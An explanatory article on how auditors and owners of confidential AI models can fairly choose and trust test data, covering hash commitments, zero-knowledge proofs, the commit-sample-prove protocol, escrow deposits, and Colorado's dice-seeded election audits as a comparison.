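# Who chooses the test data in audits of confidential AI models, and how each side can trust the choice

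## Who picks the test data, and what can go wrong

An audit of an AI model is a test, carried out or checked by someone other than the model's owner, of whether the model is accurate, fair or safe enough for its use. Many of the models that regulators, customers and campaigners want to test are confidential. Companies treat the training data and the weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its answers) as trade secrets, and medical records often cannot leave the institution that holds them. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes the problems with the simple solutions. If the company publishes its data, its weights and the random seed it used, anyone can rerun the training, but the data and weights are no longer secret. If a third party inspects everything in private, both sides have to trust that party,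 and in many cases they cannot find a suitable one.

The usual alternative to handing over a confidential model is to test it on examples. The auditor gives the model a collection of test items, called the audit set, and scores its answers. The model owner reveals little beyond those answers. Because the score depends on which items are in the audit set, either side can skew the score by choosing them, and neither has much reason to trust a choice the other made in private.

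### Three ways to choose 1,000 loan applications

Suppose a bank decides on loans with a confidential model, and an auditor wants to know whether the model treats men and women alike. The auditor will test it on 1,000 of the 50,000 past applications the bank has on file. Unknown to the auditor, the model approves 60% of the men in the file and 42% of the women. The adverse impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, here 0.70. An old rule of thumb in American employment law treats any ratio below 0.80 as a cause for concern.

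If the bank supplies the applications, it can run its model on every file beforehand and see which women the model approves. A fair pick of 500 men and 500 women would contain about 210 approved women. If the bank swaps 60 declined women for 60 approved ones, the sample shows 270 approvals out of 500, or 54%, and the ratio of women's to men's approval rates rises to 0.90, even though every application is genuine. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) found that such a sample can sometimes pass a supervisor's statistical checks. They advise auditors to insist on large samples and not to let the owner choose freely.

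Owners still supply the data because they have it. In December 2020 Upstart, an American company whose model prices and approves consumer loans, reached an agreement with two advocacy groups that suspected the model of disadvantaging Black borrowers and other borrowers of colour. Upstart denied any wrongdoing. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) required Upstart to give the auditor, the law firm Relman Colfax, "a sufficient sample of representative data" but let it keep its source code private. Upstart also paid for the audit, though the fee could not depend on the findings.

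The auditor limited the owner's control over the test data by defining the group of applicants itself. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) explains that the firm measured disparities on applicants from the first quarter of 2021. It left out those whom every partner bank's own criteria would have excluded, since Upstart's model never assessed them. It compared the remaining applicants with all applicants and found very similar shares of each protected group. The firm still relied on Upstart for the records and for the flags that marked each applicant's likely race and sex. Lenders outside the mortgage business usually don't know either, so they estimate race from surname and address, and sex from first name. The audit nonetheless found that Black applicants fell below the firm's own threshold, a ratio of 0.90, which is evidence against crude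 selection in Upstart's favour but does not rule out subtle selection.

The auditor could supply the applications instead, which would stop the bank from choosing ones that favour its model. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes this as the ordinary black-box audit, in which the auditor gathers or generates the data and asks the owner for the model's answer to each item. But the auditor has no loan applications of its own, and the borrowers in a public credit data set may differ greatly from the bank's customers. A hostile auditor could also skew the result deliberately. Suppose a model normally approves 60% of both men and women. If the auditor fills the female half of the audit set with thin credit histories, so that the model approves 240 of the 500 women instead of the usual 300, the ratio of women's approval rate to men's will be reported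 as 0.80. If the auditor publishes only the total, the bank has no way to show that the data was skewed.

Whichever side chooses the audit data, the owner may see it while still able to change the model. In the extreme case, the bank builds a model that looks up the 1,000 applications in a table, returns the right answer for each, and treats all other applicants however the bank likes. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) reports that when one company audits another's model, the auditor typically discloses the data to the owner, and nothing obliges the owner to finish the model first. The paper shows that an owner can exploit this to pass an audit with a model that behaves badly on fresh data.

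The obvious remedies conflict. A bank that fears a hostile audit set will ask to inspect the items beforehand, but the auditor doesn't want the bank to see them early. The Upstart agreement was a compromise. The auditor had to show the parties its test method before running the tests and consider their comments in good faith, but the auditor still chose the tests.

Random selection avoids having either side choose the test data. The parties agree on a candidate pool, a fixed collection larger than the audit set (here, say, all 50,000 applications), number the items, and use random numbers to pick 1,000 of them. Neither side can favour an item, and because the bank cannot tell which applications will be picked, it can be confident of passing only if its model does well across the whole pool.

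A larger random sample is likely to match the pool more closely. Luck and colleagues use a standard bound, in which the chance that the error rate on *n* randomly drawn items differs from the true error rate by more than a margin δ is at most 2e^(−2nδ²). Ten thousand items with a margin of two percentage points, or 40,000 with a margin of one, bring that chance below one in a thousand. At the same one-in-a-thousand level, the bank's 1,000 applications leave a margin of about six points. The margin is much wider for small groups. If only 50 of the 1,000 applicants are over 62, their margin is about 28 points, even if the draw is honest.

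Even if the sample is drawn at random, the two sides can still disagree about the pool it comes from. If the bank's file omits everyone whom a branch clerk turned away before their application reached the model, the sample will omit them too. If the bank knows the whole pool, it can in principle tune the model to all 50,000 applications, and a good score will then be weak evidence of how the model will perform on next year's customers. Somebody also has to produce the random numbers, preferably from a public seed, which is a number generated in the open that anyone can use to recompute the draw.

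### The order of events

An audit of a confidential model therefore has to guard against an owner who picks flattering data, an owner who sees the data before the model is fixed, and an auditor who picks unrepresentative or hostile data. Much of the protection comes from the order in which the parties act. For the bank, a careful order would be as follows.

1. The bank fixes the model. It publishes a commitment to the model file, a short code that pins the file down without revealing it, and from then on anyone can detect a swap.
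2. Whoever holds the pool fixes the pool, again with a commitment. The rules on which applications belong in it have to be final by now, because after the draw each side will know which exclusions would help it.
3. The parties draw the items, using a random number that neither could have known during the two steps before.
4. The bank runs the model on the 1,000 applications, or lets somebody else run it under conditions that keep it secret. The auditor needs some assurance that the answers come from the committed model.
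5. The auditor scores the answers. This takes more than the applications: it takes the correct answers, or in a fairness test the group to which each applicant belongs, and whoever supplies those labels has a hand in the result.
6. The auditor publishes the score, with enough about the procedure for outsiders to check it. The parties have to settle beforehand how much detail goes out. The Upstart agreement barred the auditor from publishing the specific results of any test.
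7. The parties deal with the exposed items, meaning those that the bank has now seen and could train its next model on. They can retire them, replace them, or arrange the test so that the bank never sees them.

The order of the two opening steps matters only if the bank can see the pool. When the pool comes from the bank's own files, the bank knows every item, and only the draw is unpredictable. When the auditor holds the pool, the bank should commit to its model before the auditor reveals anything.

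Upstart updated its model before its auditor, Relman Colfax, had finished analyzing it. The third report in the series (Relman Colfax, 2022) identified an alternative model that would probably have served the business adequately and caused fewer disparities for Black applicants. Because of the update, the firm recommended that Upstart apply the method to its current and future models rather than adopt that alternative. Nothing here suggests bad faith, since lenders often revise their models, but the detailed findings described a model that Upstart no longer used. According to the final report (Relman Colfax, 2024), Upstart adopted nearly all the recommendations but rejected one, on how closely a fairer model must match the existing one's performance. That disagreement would have arisen whichever applicants were in the test data.

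### Commitments and hashes

The commitments in this timeline usually use a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. One common hash function, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters. For example, the SHA-256 hash of a text file containing only "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", with no full stop or line break, begins d7a8fbb3 and ends 37c9e592. Adding a full stop changes the hash to one that begins ef537f25 and ends 8635fb6c. Anyone can reproduce these hashes on an ordinary computer.

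If the bank publishes the hash of its model file on Monday and shows the file to a judge a year later, the judge can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. A match means the file has not changed, because nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Cryptographers call this property binding.

A commitment must also be hiding, meaning that the published code must not reveal the contents. A hash of the file alone can fail to do this. If the file contains only the word "approve" or the word "decline", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. Mixing a long random string into the file before hashing it prevents this. Luck and colleagues therefore define a commitment as a function of two inputs, the message and a fresh random value. To open the commitment later, its maker reveals both, and everyone else recomputes the code to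 check it.

Either party can commit to any file. In the protocol of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the owner publishes one commitment for every training example and another for the finished weights. An auditor can commit to a pool of test items in the same way, and so prove afterwards that it did not add harder ones after seeing the model's answers. This approach, in which a party fixes something first and later discloses it or is tested on it, is called commit-and-reveal. A commitment does not show the quality of what was committed, because a pool of absurd applications can be hashed just as a good one can.

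### Zero-knowledge proofs, and where the data came from

Once the bank has committed to its model, the auditor still has to check whether that model, and not a more lenient one, produced the 1,000 answers. The bank could open the commitment, but that would reveal the model. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem because it convinces a second party that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about that data.

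A standard illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, that are otherwise identical. Ann can see the difference, but Ben is colour-blind and suspects that the balls are the same. Ben holds one in each hand behind his back, chooses at random whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks Ann whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, Ann could only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be confident that the balls differ, but he still does not know which one is red.

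In an audit, the bank plays Ann's part. It might state that the model behind this commitment makes at most 50 errors on these 1,000 applications. The auditor knows the commitment and the applications, but only the bank knows the model. Software turns the model's whole calculation into equations that the bank can prove it has satisfied. The bank can always convince the auditor of a true statement, but has only a negligible chance of convincing it of a false one. Producing the proof takes a lot of computing time. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues needed between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, to prove a single training step of a small image classifier on a single image, though checking the proof took about ten milliseconds. Their method hides the model's weights but not its architecture, meaning its layers and how they connect.

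A proof can also let customers check that the model they are using is the one that earned the published scores. In the scheme of *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), the owner publishes the scores with a proof that contains a hash of the model's weights. A customer who later sends the model a question gets back the answer, a proof that the model computed it, and the same hash.

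The audit set is part of the statement being proved, like the figure 50 in "at most 50 errors", so the proof is equally valid whether the 1,000 applications were drawn at random from the bank's files or picked by the bank. Luck and colleagues give the example of a protocol by Zhang and colleagues that proves the accuracy of decision trees, models that reach a decision through a chain of simple questions. Its security definition ties the proof to one data set, and the description of the protocol does not explain how anyone samples that data set. The definition is sound, but it does not cover how the model will treat people outside the audit set, which is usually what an auditor wants to know.

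Other designers acknowledge this limit. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues concede that their protocol does not protect against someone who has manipulated the data. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes authenticated training data. Its threat model, the list of attacks that a design is supposed to withstand, excludes an owner who forges or freely chooses the data. Committing to the data does not solve the problem. In the protocol of *Confidential Guardian* (2025), which tests whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, the owner commits to both the reference data and the model. The owner then cannot change the data partway through, but could have started with data chosen to make the model look good.

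The owner's protection has a similar gap. Luck and colleagues prove that an honest owner with a good model will almost certainly pass their audit, in which the owner commits to the model before the auditor draws the data. They assume that the auditor follows the protocol and draws at random from the population in question. An auditor who instead chose the 1,000 hardest applications it could find would receive an equally valid proof, but of a bad score.

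## Fixing the model before the test data is revealed

In a July 2026 paper, Luck and colleagues measured the danger of letting an owner see the test data before it commits to a model. A model certified at over 99% accuracy on test data known beforehand scored under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. To prevent this, they propose a protocol called commit-sample-prove, which mostly reorders familiar steps.

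### Commit, sample, prove

Many earlier designs for auditing a hidden model follow the same outline. The auditor sends the owner the test data (or both use a public data set), the owner commits to its model, and the owner then proves that the committed model does well enough on that data. Luck and colleagues have the owner commit first:

1. The owner computes a commitment from its model file and a random string, and sends the commitment to the auditor.
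2. The auditor draws *n* test items at random from the population that the audit is about, and sends them to the owner with their correct answers.
3. The owner proves in zero knowledge that it knows a model and a random string that together produce the commitment, and that this model's error rate on the *n* items does not exceed the pass mark.
4. The auditor checks the proof and records a pass or a fail. If the model passes, the auditor can sign the commitment, and customers can later demand proof that their answers come from the model behind it.

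The auditor never sees the model, and it doesn't see the individual answers either. It learns only whether the model passed.

The order matters because even a sound proof, one that a dishonest owner has almost no chance of faking, covers only the test items it names. Extending the result to the whole population requires a statistical inference, which is valid only if the model does not depend on the sample. When the owner commits to a model before seeing the items, they are an ordinary random sample of its behaviour. Otherwise, a 1% error rate on them is compatible with almost any error rate elsewhere.

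The commitment must be binding, because an owner who could find two models that fit it could choose between them after seeing the data. The paper's security proof rules this out using a hypothetical procedure that reruns the owner's side of the protocol on fresh samples and recovers the model behind each successful proof. If the same model comes out each time, it has passed on a sample its owner could not have anticipated. If two different models come out, the commitment scheme has been broken, which nobody knows how to do in practice. The chance that a bad model passes is therefore at most the chance of a misleading sample plus the chance of cheating the proof system. Designers can make the chance of cheating negligible, so the strength of the audit depends on the size of the sample.

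### How much a pass proves

Suppose the auditor will accept a true error rate of up to 5%. A model within that limit can still have a higher error rate on a random sample, so the auditor passes any model whose sample error rate is at most 5% + δ, where δ is a small margin. If the owner fixed the model before the draw, the bound given earlier applies, and the chance that the sample error rate differs from the true one by δ or more is at most 2 · exp(−2*n*δ²).

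With 10,000 items and a margin of two percentage points (δ = 0.02), the bound is 2 · exp(−8), or about 0.0007. The pass mark is 7%, the 5% limit plus the margin. A model with a true error rate of 5% or less has under a 0.1% chance of failing, and a model with a true error rate above 9% has under a 0.1% chance of passing. A pass is therefore evidence that the true error rate is at most 9%, although the auditor set out to enforce 5%.

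The theorem gives no guarantee for models with true error rates between 5% and 9%. In practice the uncertain range is narrower, because the formula has to hold for every possible error rate and is loose when errors are rare. A direct calculation for 10,000 items shows that a model with a true error rate of 6% passes almost every time, one at 7% passes about half the time, and one at 8% passes roughly once in 10,000 audits. An auditor who wants a tighter guarantee can use more items, though halving the margin takes four times as many. With 40,000 items and a margin of one point, the chance of a wrong verdict stays the same, the pass mark drops to 6%, and a pass implies a true error rate of at most 7%.

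Fairness tests need even more data. Luck and colleagues analyze demographic parity, which compares the rates at which a model approves two groups. Because the auditor must estimate two rates, the pass mark is the allowed gap plus 2δ, and a pass implies a true gap of at most the allowed gap plus 4δ. The chance of a wrong verdict is at most 4 · exp(−2*m*δ²), where *m* is the size of the smaller group.

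With the bank's audit set of 500 men and 500 women, δ has to be about nine points to keep the chance of a wrong verdict under 0.1%. If the auditor allows a gap of five points, any model with a measured gap below about 23 points passes, so the bank's model, with its true gap of 18 points, would usually pass. Reducing δ to one point takes about 41,500 people in the smaller group. Sharper statistical methods would need fewer people, but the size of the smaller group would still limit how small δ can be.

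### Nine earlier protocols

Luck and colleagues examined nine published protocols to see whether a model's owner could know the test data before fixing the model. They judged six to be at least partly vulnerable. Three of these prove accuracy: Zhang and colleagues' protocol for decision trees, zkCNN for image-recognition networks, and ezDPS for an older style of classifier. Confidential-PROFITT and P2NIA deal with fairness between groups, and Confidential-DPproof deals with the privacy of the people in the training data.

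*Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) requires the owner to commit to the model before the customer reveals any test data. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) checks the model's fairness on the questions that real customers send. FairProof gives each customer a certificate about their own case.

| Protocol | What it certifies | Who supplies the test data | Does the owner fix the model before knowing the data? | Can commit-sample-prove repair it? |
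|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy | Not specified; may be public | Not specified | Yes, directly |
| zkCNN | Accuracy | Not specified; may be public | Not specified | Yes, directly |
| ezDPS | Accuracy | Not specified; may be public | Not specified | Yes, directly |
| Confidential-PROFITT | Group fairness | Owner, from its training data | No | Perhaps, with more analysis |
| P2NIA | Group fairness | Owner, as synthetic data | No | No repair proposed |
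| Confidential-DPproof | Private training | Owner, from its training data | No | No |
| OATH, by Franzese and colleagues | Group fairness | Usually the owner, then real customers | Only for the customers' data | Not needed |
| FairProof | Individual fairness | Nobody; each customer's case is the test | Does not arise | Not needed |
| Kang and colleagues | Accuracy | Customer | Yes | Not needed |

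The three accuracy protocols at the top don't specify when the owner gets the test data, and all three papers mention public data sets, which an owner can study in advance. The repair is simple because the protocols' proofs are sound and can serve unchanged as the third step of commit-sample-prove.

Confidential-PROFITT is harder to repair. It assumes that the owner commits to its training data honestly, so the proof certifies roughly that the model is fair on data the owner chose. An auditor could substitute its own sample, but the protocol also checks fairness at the intermediate branches of the decision tree, and someone would have to show that those checks remain valid on fresh data.

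In P2NIA, the owner generates artificial records from part of its training data and hands them over together with the model's predictions. Nothing proves that the model made those predictions, so the owner could replace them with better ones. Luck and colleagues point out that adding such proofs would not be enough, because the owner would still be producing the test data.

Confidential-DPproof lets a model's owner prove that it trained the model with differential privacy, a method that adds random noise so that no one person's record has much influence on the result. The owner necessarily chooses its own training data, so an auditor has no test set to draw. One possible safeguard against forged data is for every person to sign their own record with a personal key, so that the owner could prove that each record came from a separate individual. Nobody has yet developed an efficient version,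 or shown that it would stop other ways of forging the data.

FairProof certifies, for each customer, how far the model treats similar people alike, so there is no common test set for an owner to study. However, Franzese and colleagues put the customer's wait for a proof at around four minutes for a network of only 130 parameters. FairProof also gives no assurance before the model goes into use.

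Even the three sound designs certify less than commit-sample-prove. Their guarantees cover the test set, or the queries customers have already sent, and include no bound for other data from the same population.

### Checking against real customers

Franzese and colleagues decided against having the auditor supply the data for the fairness test by default. Gathering data would take the auditor time and money, and a dishonest auditor could rig it. They instead let the owner choose the data and then check that choice against real customers.

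The owner first commits to its model and to a data set of its own, and proves that the approval rates of different groups in that data differ by less than a public limit. Once the model is in service, the customer and the owner sign the messages they send each other for each query, and the customer sends the auditor a hash of the query and the answer. The auditor can't read the query from the hash, but the owner can no longer alter the record without being caught. If a record later fails to match, the signed messages show who is at fault.

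In the final phase, the owner proves in zero knowledge that its answers to all the recorded queries stayed within the limit. The auditor also checks a sample of the queries to confirm that the committed model answered them and that the records match the hashes. The sample size stays roughly constant regardless of the number of customers. An owner who tuned its model to an unrepresentative data set at the start would probably fail at this stage.

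This approach catches an unfair model only after it has decided real cases. Demographic parity is easier to check this way than accuracy, because it needs only a count of approvals in each group. An accuracy test needs the right answers, and a lender may not find out for years whether a borrower repays. The approach also relies on every query recording the customer's group, which lenders such as Upstart had to guess from names and addresses.

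Franzese and colleagues also assume that the owner, the auditor and the customers do not collude, reasoning that the law severely punishes collusion between companies and regulators. They further assume that no one can invent customers. Otherwise, an owner could fill the record with queries that make the model look good.

### Deposits on both sides

Kang and colleagues designed their protocol for a customer who wants to check a model's accuracy before buying the model or paying for its predictions. The customer supplies the test set, and there is no independent auditor. Because each side could profit from cheating the other, both leave a deposit with an automatic escrow service that pays out by fixed rules.

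The amounts depend on what it costs to obtain a labelled test item, to prove the model's answer to one item, and to run the model on one item without a proof. Suppose these costs are $2, 17 cents and 0.1 cents, and the test set has 600 items. The fuller version of the protocol then works as follows.

1. The owner commits to the model's weights and discloses its architecture. The customer commits to the 600 items by publishing a hash of them.
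2. Each side deposits twice the cost of the test set, $2,400, plus a small fee for the escrow service.
3. The owner picks some of the items at random as a preview, say 100, and the customer has to send them. A customer who quits at this point forfeits its deposit to the owner.
4. The owner runs its model on the preview and decides whether to continue. An owner who quits now gets its deposit back, and the customer pays it for running the 100 items, which comes to ten cents.
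5. The customer sends the other 500 items. An owner who quits from here on forfeits $2,400 to the customer.
6. The owner sends its answers to the 500 items, with proofs. If the model reaches the agreed accuracy, the customer pays about $170, twice the owner's computing costs. If not, the owner forfeits $2,400.

A party that stops responding partway through also forfeits its money. To enforce this, the customer first sends the items encrypted and publishes the key only after the owner signs a receipt. Neither party can later claim that the data never arrived.

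The preview protects the owner. Without it, a customer could fill the test set with absurd items and collect $2,400 when the model fails. Because the customer has already committed to all 600 items and the owner picks which ones to preview, the owner will usually notice a badly skewed set.

The drawback of this protection is that the owner can leave right after seeing part of the test. In the example, it keeps 100 labelled items that cost the customer $200 to obtain, and the customer also pays it ten cents. In the simpler version of the protocol, the owner sees all 600 items before deciding. In the original text, an owner who refuses to prove the required accuracy forfeits its deposit only if it has already agreed to continue, although Luck and colleagues summarise the rules as if it always does.

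Another rule discourages owners from collecting test items this way. Each model needs a stake of 1,000 times the cost of the preview items, here $200,000, which makes it expensive for one company to pose as many. Even if the owner valued every preview at its full cost, it would have to quit 1,000 times for the previews to be worth as much as the stake.

Customers can also refuse to deal with any owner that fails more than 1% of its verifications. To stay within that limit after one failure, an owner would have to stage 99 successes with pretend customers, paying the escrow fee for both sides each time. Kang and colleagues set the fee so that this costs more than the owner earns by quitting. They leave out the cost of proofs for the staged runs, about $8,400 in the example, so the deterrent is stronger than they claim.

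The same rules are hard on small and new companies. An owner has no reason to take part unless its model is worth more to it than the $200,000 stake. A new company that fails its first verification has a 100% failure rate and would need 99 straight passes before a customer who applied the rule strictly would deal with it.

The customer's commitment also doesn't guarantee a good test set. Kang and colleagues calculate the sample size with the same kind of bound as commit-sample-prove. That bound assumes random items, but no step requires the customer to draw them at random. The owner can use the preview to check whether the remaining items resemble the ones it has seen, but neither party can use it to check whether the whole set resembles the cases the model will handle in use.

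### What the proofs cost

In 2022, Kang and colleagues estimated the price of verifying a model's accuracy on rented cloud computers. They used a small version of MobileNet, an image-recognition network, whose five best guesses included the right label for 59% of the photographs in a standard collection. At 95% confidence, verifying its accuracy to within five percentage points took 600 images and cost $99.93, while verifying it to within one point took 14,979 images and cost $2,494.90.

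That is about 17 cents an image, so the 10,000 items in the worked example above would cost roughly $1,670. They compared these sums with the $85,000 that even a moderately large training data set could cost at the time. A more accurate version of the network took about 41 minutes of computing to prove a single answer, compared with less than three minutes for the small one.

After the test, the customer may still worry that the owner will serve a cheaper model. Proving every answer would be expensive, so Kang and colleagues let the owner send predictions without proofs and let the customer contest a random sample. Checking 72 predictions cost $11.99 and was enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the owner had tampered with no more than 5% of all predictions. Lowering that limit to 1% took 366 predictions and cost $60.96.

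In 2024, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues put the cost of an audit as low as $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. The same year, Franzese and colleagues reported an average of 9.7 seconds per query for a network with 42.5 million parameters. They kept the average low by proving only a sample of the answers in full. They estimated that Mystique, an earlier proof system for neural networks, would need about nine minutes to prove one answer from a network such as ResNet-101, an image classifier.

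Commit-sample-prove requires a proof that covers every test item. At nine minutes per item, 10,000 items would take 1,500 hours, or about two months on one machine. An owner could spread the work over many machines but would still pay for the same total computing time. These figures date from 2022 and 2024 and are for networks far smaller than today's large language models, so they are a poor guide to what auditing a large language model would cost now.

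### When a failed owner comes back

A commitment stops an owner from swapping models during an audit, but an owner who fails can still change the model and commit again. Luck and colleagues analyse a single run of their protocol, so their error bound doesn't cover repeated attempts.

Repeat audits are often useful, since an owner who learns that its model is inaccurate should fix it and have it tested again. But an owner can also submit a new model that is no better and hope for a luckier sample. Suppose an auditor tests 200 items and passes any model that makes at most ten errors. A model with a true error rate of 9% passes about one time in 40. An owner who makes 20 attempts, each with a new model of that quality and a fresh sample, has about a 40% chance of passing at least once, and the certificate would be identical to one earned on the first try.

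Large samples nearly remove this danger. With 10,000 items and a pass mark of 7%, the same owner could try thousands of times and almost certainly fail every time. An auditor who wants a formal guarantee can divide the acceptable chance of error by the number of attempts it will allow. With a margin of two points and a total chance of error of 0.1%, the auditor needs about 9,500 items for a single attempt, 13,250 per attempt if it allows 20, and 18,100 per attempt if it allows 1,000. Every attempt needs new items, so 20 attempts would use about 265,000. If the auditor reused old items, the owner would know the test data before committing to the next model, which commit-sample-prove was meant to prevent.

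An owner can quietly go to several auditors and publish only the pass, so someone also has to count the attempts. A public register would help if owners had to enter every commitment before the auditor draws the data, so that failures stayed on record. The 1% rule of Kang and colleagues works in a similar way within one marketplace, where a company that wants to get rid of a bad record must put up a new stake. Neither commit-sample-prove nor any of the zero-knowledge proofs described here includes a count of attempts.

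### Dishonest auditors and used data

Luck and colleagues assume an "honest-but-curious" auditor, one that follows every step but tries to learn the model from what it receives. They note that a stronger kind of proof would keep the model secret even from an auditor who broke the rules. Such a proof would not protect the owner's score, which would still depend on the auditor drawing the test items fairly. The owner sees the items but may struggle to show that they are unrepresentative, especially if the difference is subtle.

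An auditor could also favour the owner by passing on the test items before the owner commits to a model. The model would then no longer be independent of the sample, but the messages exchanged would look the same as in an honest audit. Public random numbers would let outsiders check the draw if somebody had fixed the candidate pool beforehand.

Even when everyone follows the protocol, its second step shows the owner all the test items and their correct answers. Luck and colleagues conclude that a secure audit is unlikely to be possible with public test data, or with test data that the auditor reuses after the owner has learned much of it. Auditors therefore have to gather fresh items regularly, use further cryptography to hide the items from the owner during the test, or audit continuously on users' own queries, as OATH does.

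For a small model, the data may cost more than the proofs. At $2 an item, 10,000 labelled items cost $20,000, about twelve times the cost of the proofs at the 2022 rate, and the auditor has to pay it again for each new version of the model. Some data is also too scarce to buy in that quantity. A hospital that sees 300 cases of a rare disease a year would need more than 30 years to collect 10,000.

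## Dice rolls and ballot samples in Colorado's election audits

In commit-sample-prove, the owner has to trust that the auditor drew the test items fairly. Election officials have a similar problem when they check a count, because the losing side may suspect them of pulling only ballots they already know were counted correctly. After every statewide election since 2017, Colorado has addressed this by drawing the ballots in public, in a way that outsiders can repeat.

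### What the audit promises

Colorado voters mark paper ballots, and scanners count them. In a risk-limiting audit, people draw some of the ballots at random, read them by eye, and keep drawing until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they never get that evidence, they count every ballot by hand. *Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit* (2023), by the Berkeley statistician Philip Stark, defines a risk-limiting audit as one that never changes a correct outcome and has at least a stated chance of correcting a wrong one.

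The risk limit is the largest chance that an audit will miss a wrong outcome. Colorado set it at 3% for 2025, so an audit of a wrong result would have at least a 97% chance of correcting it. The chance that a certified result is wrong is a different figure, because it also depends on how often the scanners get the winner wrong.

When Colorado ran its first statewide audit, Stark told CPR News that the auditors start by assuming that the reported winner lost, and stop once the evidence against that assumption is convincing (*Colorado's First-In-The-Nation Audit Takes The Next Step Toward More Secure Elections*, 2017).

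A risk-limiting audit's guarantee depends on the full hand count at the end. In November 2008, Boulder County, Colorado, ran what its adviser called a risk-limiting audit. The audit found errors in some contests, but the county had no rule for what to do next. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) concludes that the audit was therefore not risk-limiting. If a local result was wrong, the audit had a good chance of finding an error but no guaranteed chance of correcting the result.

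### From the ballot list to the dice

The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) requires the state to publish the risk limit at least 32 days before the election. On the Friday after the election, the state chooses the target contests, which are the races the risk limit applies to. The state followed this timetable for the election of 4 November 2025, choosing the target contests on 7 November.

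Counties then had until 14 November to finish counting. Each county keeps a ballot manifest, a list of its stored ballots that records each batch's scanner, number of ballot cards and container. (A card is one sheet of paper, and a long ballot may have two.) The manifest is the election's candidate pool. Officials use it to find a card by its number, so card 41,208 might be the 58th card of a particular batch in a particular box. Counties have to keep the manifest independently of the voting system, because otherwise a scanner that lost a batch could also drop it from the list.

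The scanners also produce a cast vote record for each card, showing how the machine read it. By 2 p.m. on the tenth day after the election, each county must check that it has as many records as cards, and that the votes in the records add up to its reported totals. It then hashes the manifest and the file of records, and uploads both files and both hashes to the state. In model-audit terms, the counties are the party being audited, and this upload is their commitment.

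The Colorado Secretary of State's *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* (2025) had gone out on 10 November, seven days before the meeting. At the meeting on 17 November, 20 ten-sided dice supplied the digits of the public seed, which the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) gives as 54023377576816319259. (A coordinated election is Colorado's term for the November election in which counties and local bodies share a ballot.)

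At the first such meeting, in 2017, an official drew the names of people in the room from a hat, and each person named picked a die from another hat and rolled it. The 2024 rule likewise has the state pick audience members at random to roll, with staff stepping in if nobody attends. For the 2022 primary, staff rolled all the dice while the public watched online, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Notice of Random Seed for the Risk-limiting Post-election Audit* (2022). Those viewers had to trust that the dice were fair, though a cheat would need to control most of them, since loading ten of the 20 would still leave ten billion equally likely seeds.

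Open-source software turns the seed into ballot numbers, using a generator based on one that Stark published. Generators of this kind join the seed to a counter (1 for the first draw, 2 for the second), hash the result with SHA-256, read the hash as a number, and divide it by the number of cards. The remainder plus one gives the card's position on the list, so with 100,000 cards, a remainder of 41,207 would pick card 41,208. Changing one digit of the seed would give an unrelated set of cards.

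The Colorado Secretary of State posts the manifests, the hashes, a video of the dice meeting and a link to the software. Anyone can enter the seed in the software and check that the state assigned the right cards to each county.

The state must publish those assignments by midnight on the day of the meeting. The major political parties nominate an audit board in each county. At least two board members from different parties fetch each selected card or watch county staff fetch it, and check the seals on the container. The board enters what the voter marked, and the state compares this with the machine's record. If the evidence in a target contest doesn't meet the risk limit, the state draws more cards until it does or the county has counted everything by hand.

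### How many ballots to draw

The size of the sample depends on how close the race was. Suppose voters cast 100,000 ballots and candidate A leads candidate B by 2,000 votes, a margin of 2%. The worst mistake a scanner can make on one ballot is to record a vote for B as a vote for A, which inflates A's lead by two votes. If A did not really win, mistakes must have inflated the lead by at least 2,000 votes, so at least 1,000 of the records, or 1%, must be wrong.

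Each random draw therefore has at least a 1% chance of hitting a wrong record, and the chance that *n* draws all miss is at most 0.99^*n*. This falls below 3% at 349 ballots and below 1% at 459. For a margin *m* and a risk limit α, an audit that finds no errors needs about

*n* = 2 · ln(1/α) / *m*

ballots. At a 1% risk limit this comes to 9.2/*m*. *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016) gives a slightly larger figure, about 10/*m*, for the Kaplan-Markov method, a standard way of calculating the risk as the sample grows. That makes 500 ballots at a 2% margin. The method needs a few more than the simple argument because it must also give a valid answer when some of the records turn out to be wrong. Colorado takes its exact numbers from formulas that Stark published with Mark Lindeman, and the target contest with the closest margin determines how many cards the counties have to examine.

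The formula does not include the total number of ballots, so a sample of 500 is enough for a 2% margin whether 100,000 people voted or 2.7 million did. A closer race requires a larger sample, and at a margin of 0.1% the Australian rule gives 10,000 ballots.

Commit-sample-prove needed 10,000 items to measure an error rate to within two percentage points, about 20 times as many as the 500 ballots. The election audit needs fewer because a machine record already exists for every ballot, and the board only has to look for mismatches. Without those records, officials would have to estimate each candidate's share from the paper alone. The sample size would then be inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so halving the margin would take four times as many ballots, just as in the model audit. All participating Colorado counties now have machines that can export the records, according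 to *Colorado Audit Laws*, a summary by the American election-security group Verified Voting.

The bank in the earlier example could use the same method. It would commit to its model's decision on each of the 50,000 applications in its file and publish the totals. The auditor would draw some applications at random, and the bank would prove that the committed model gives the recorded decision on each. If the published totals met the fairness limit by a wide margin, a few hundred checks would be enough.

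### If the dice came first

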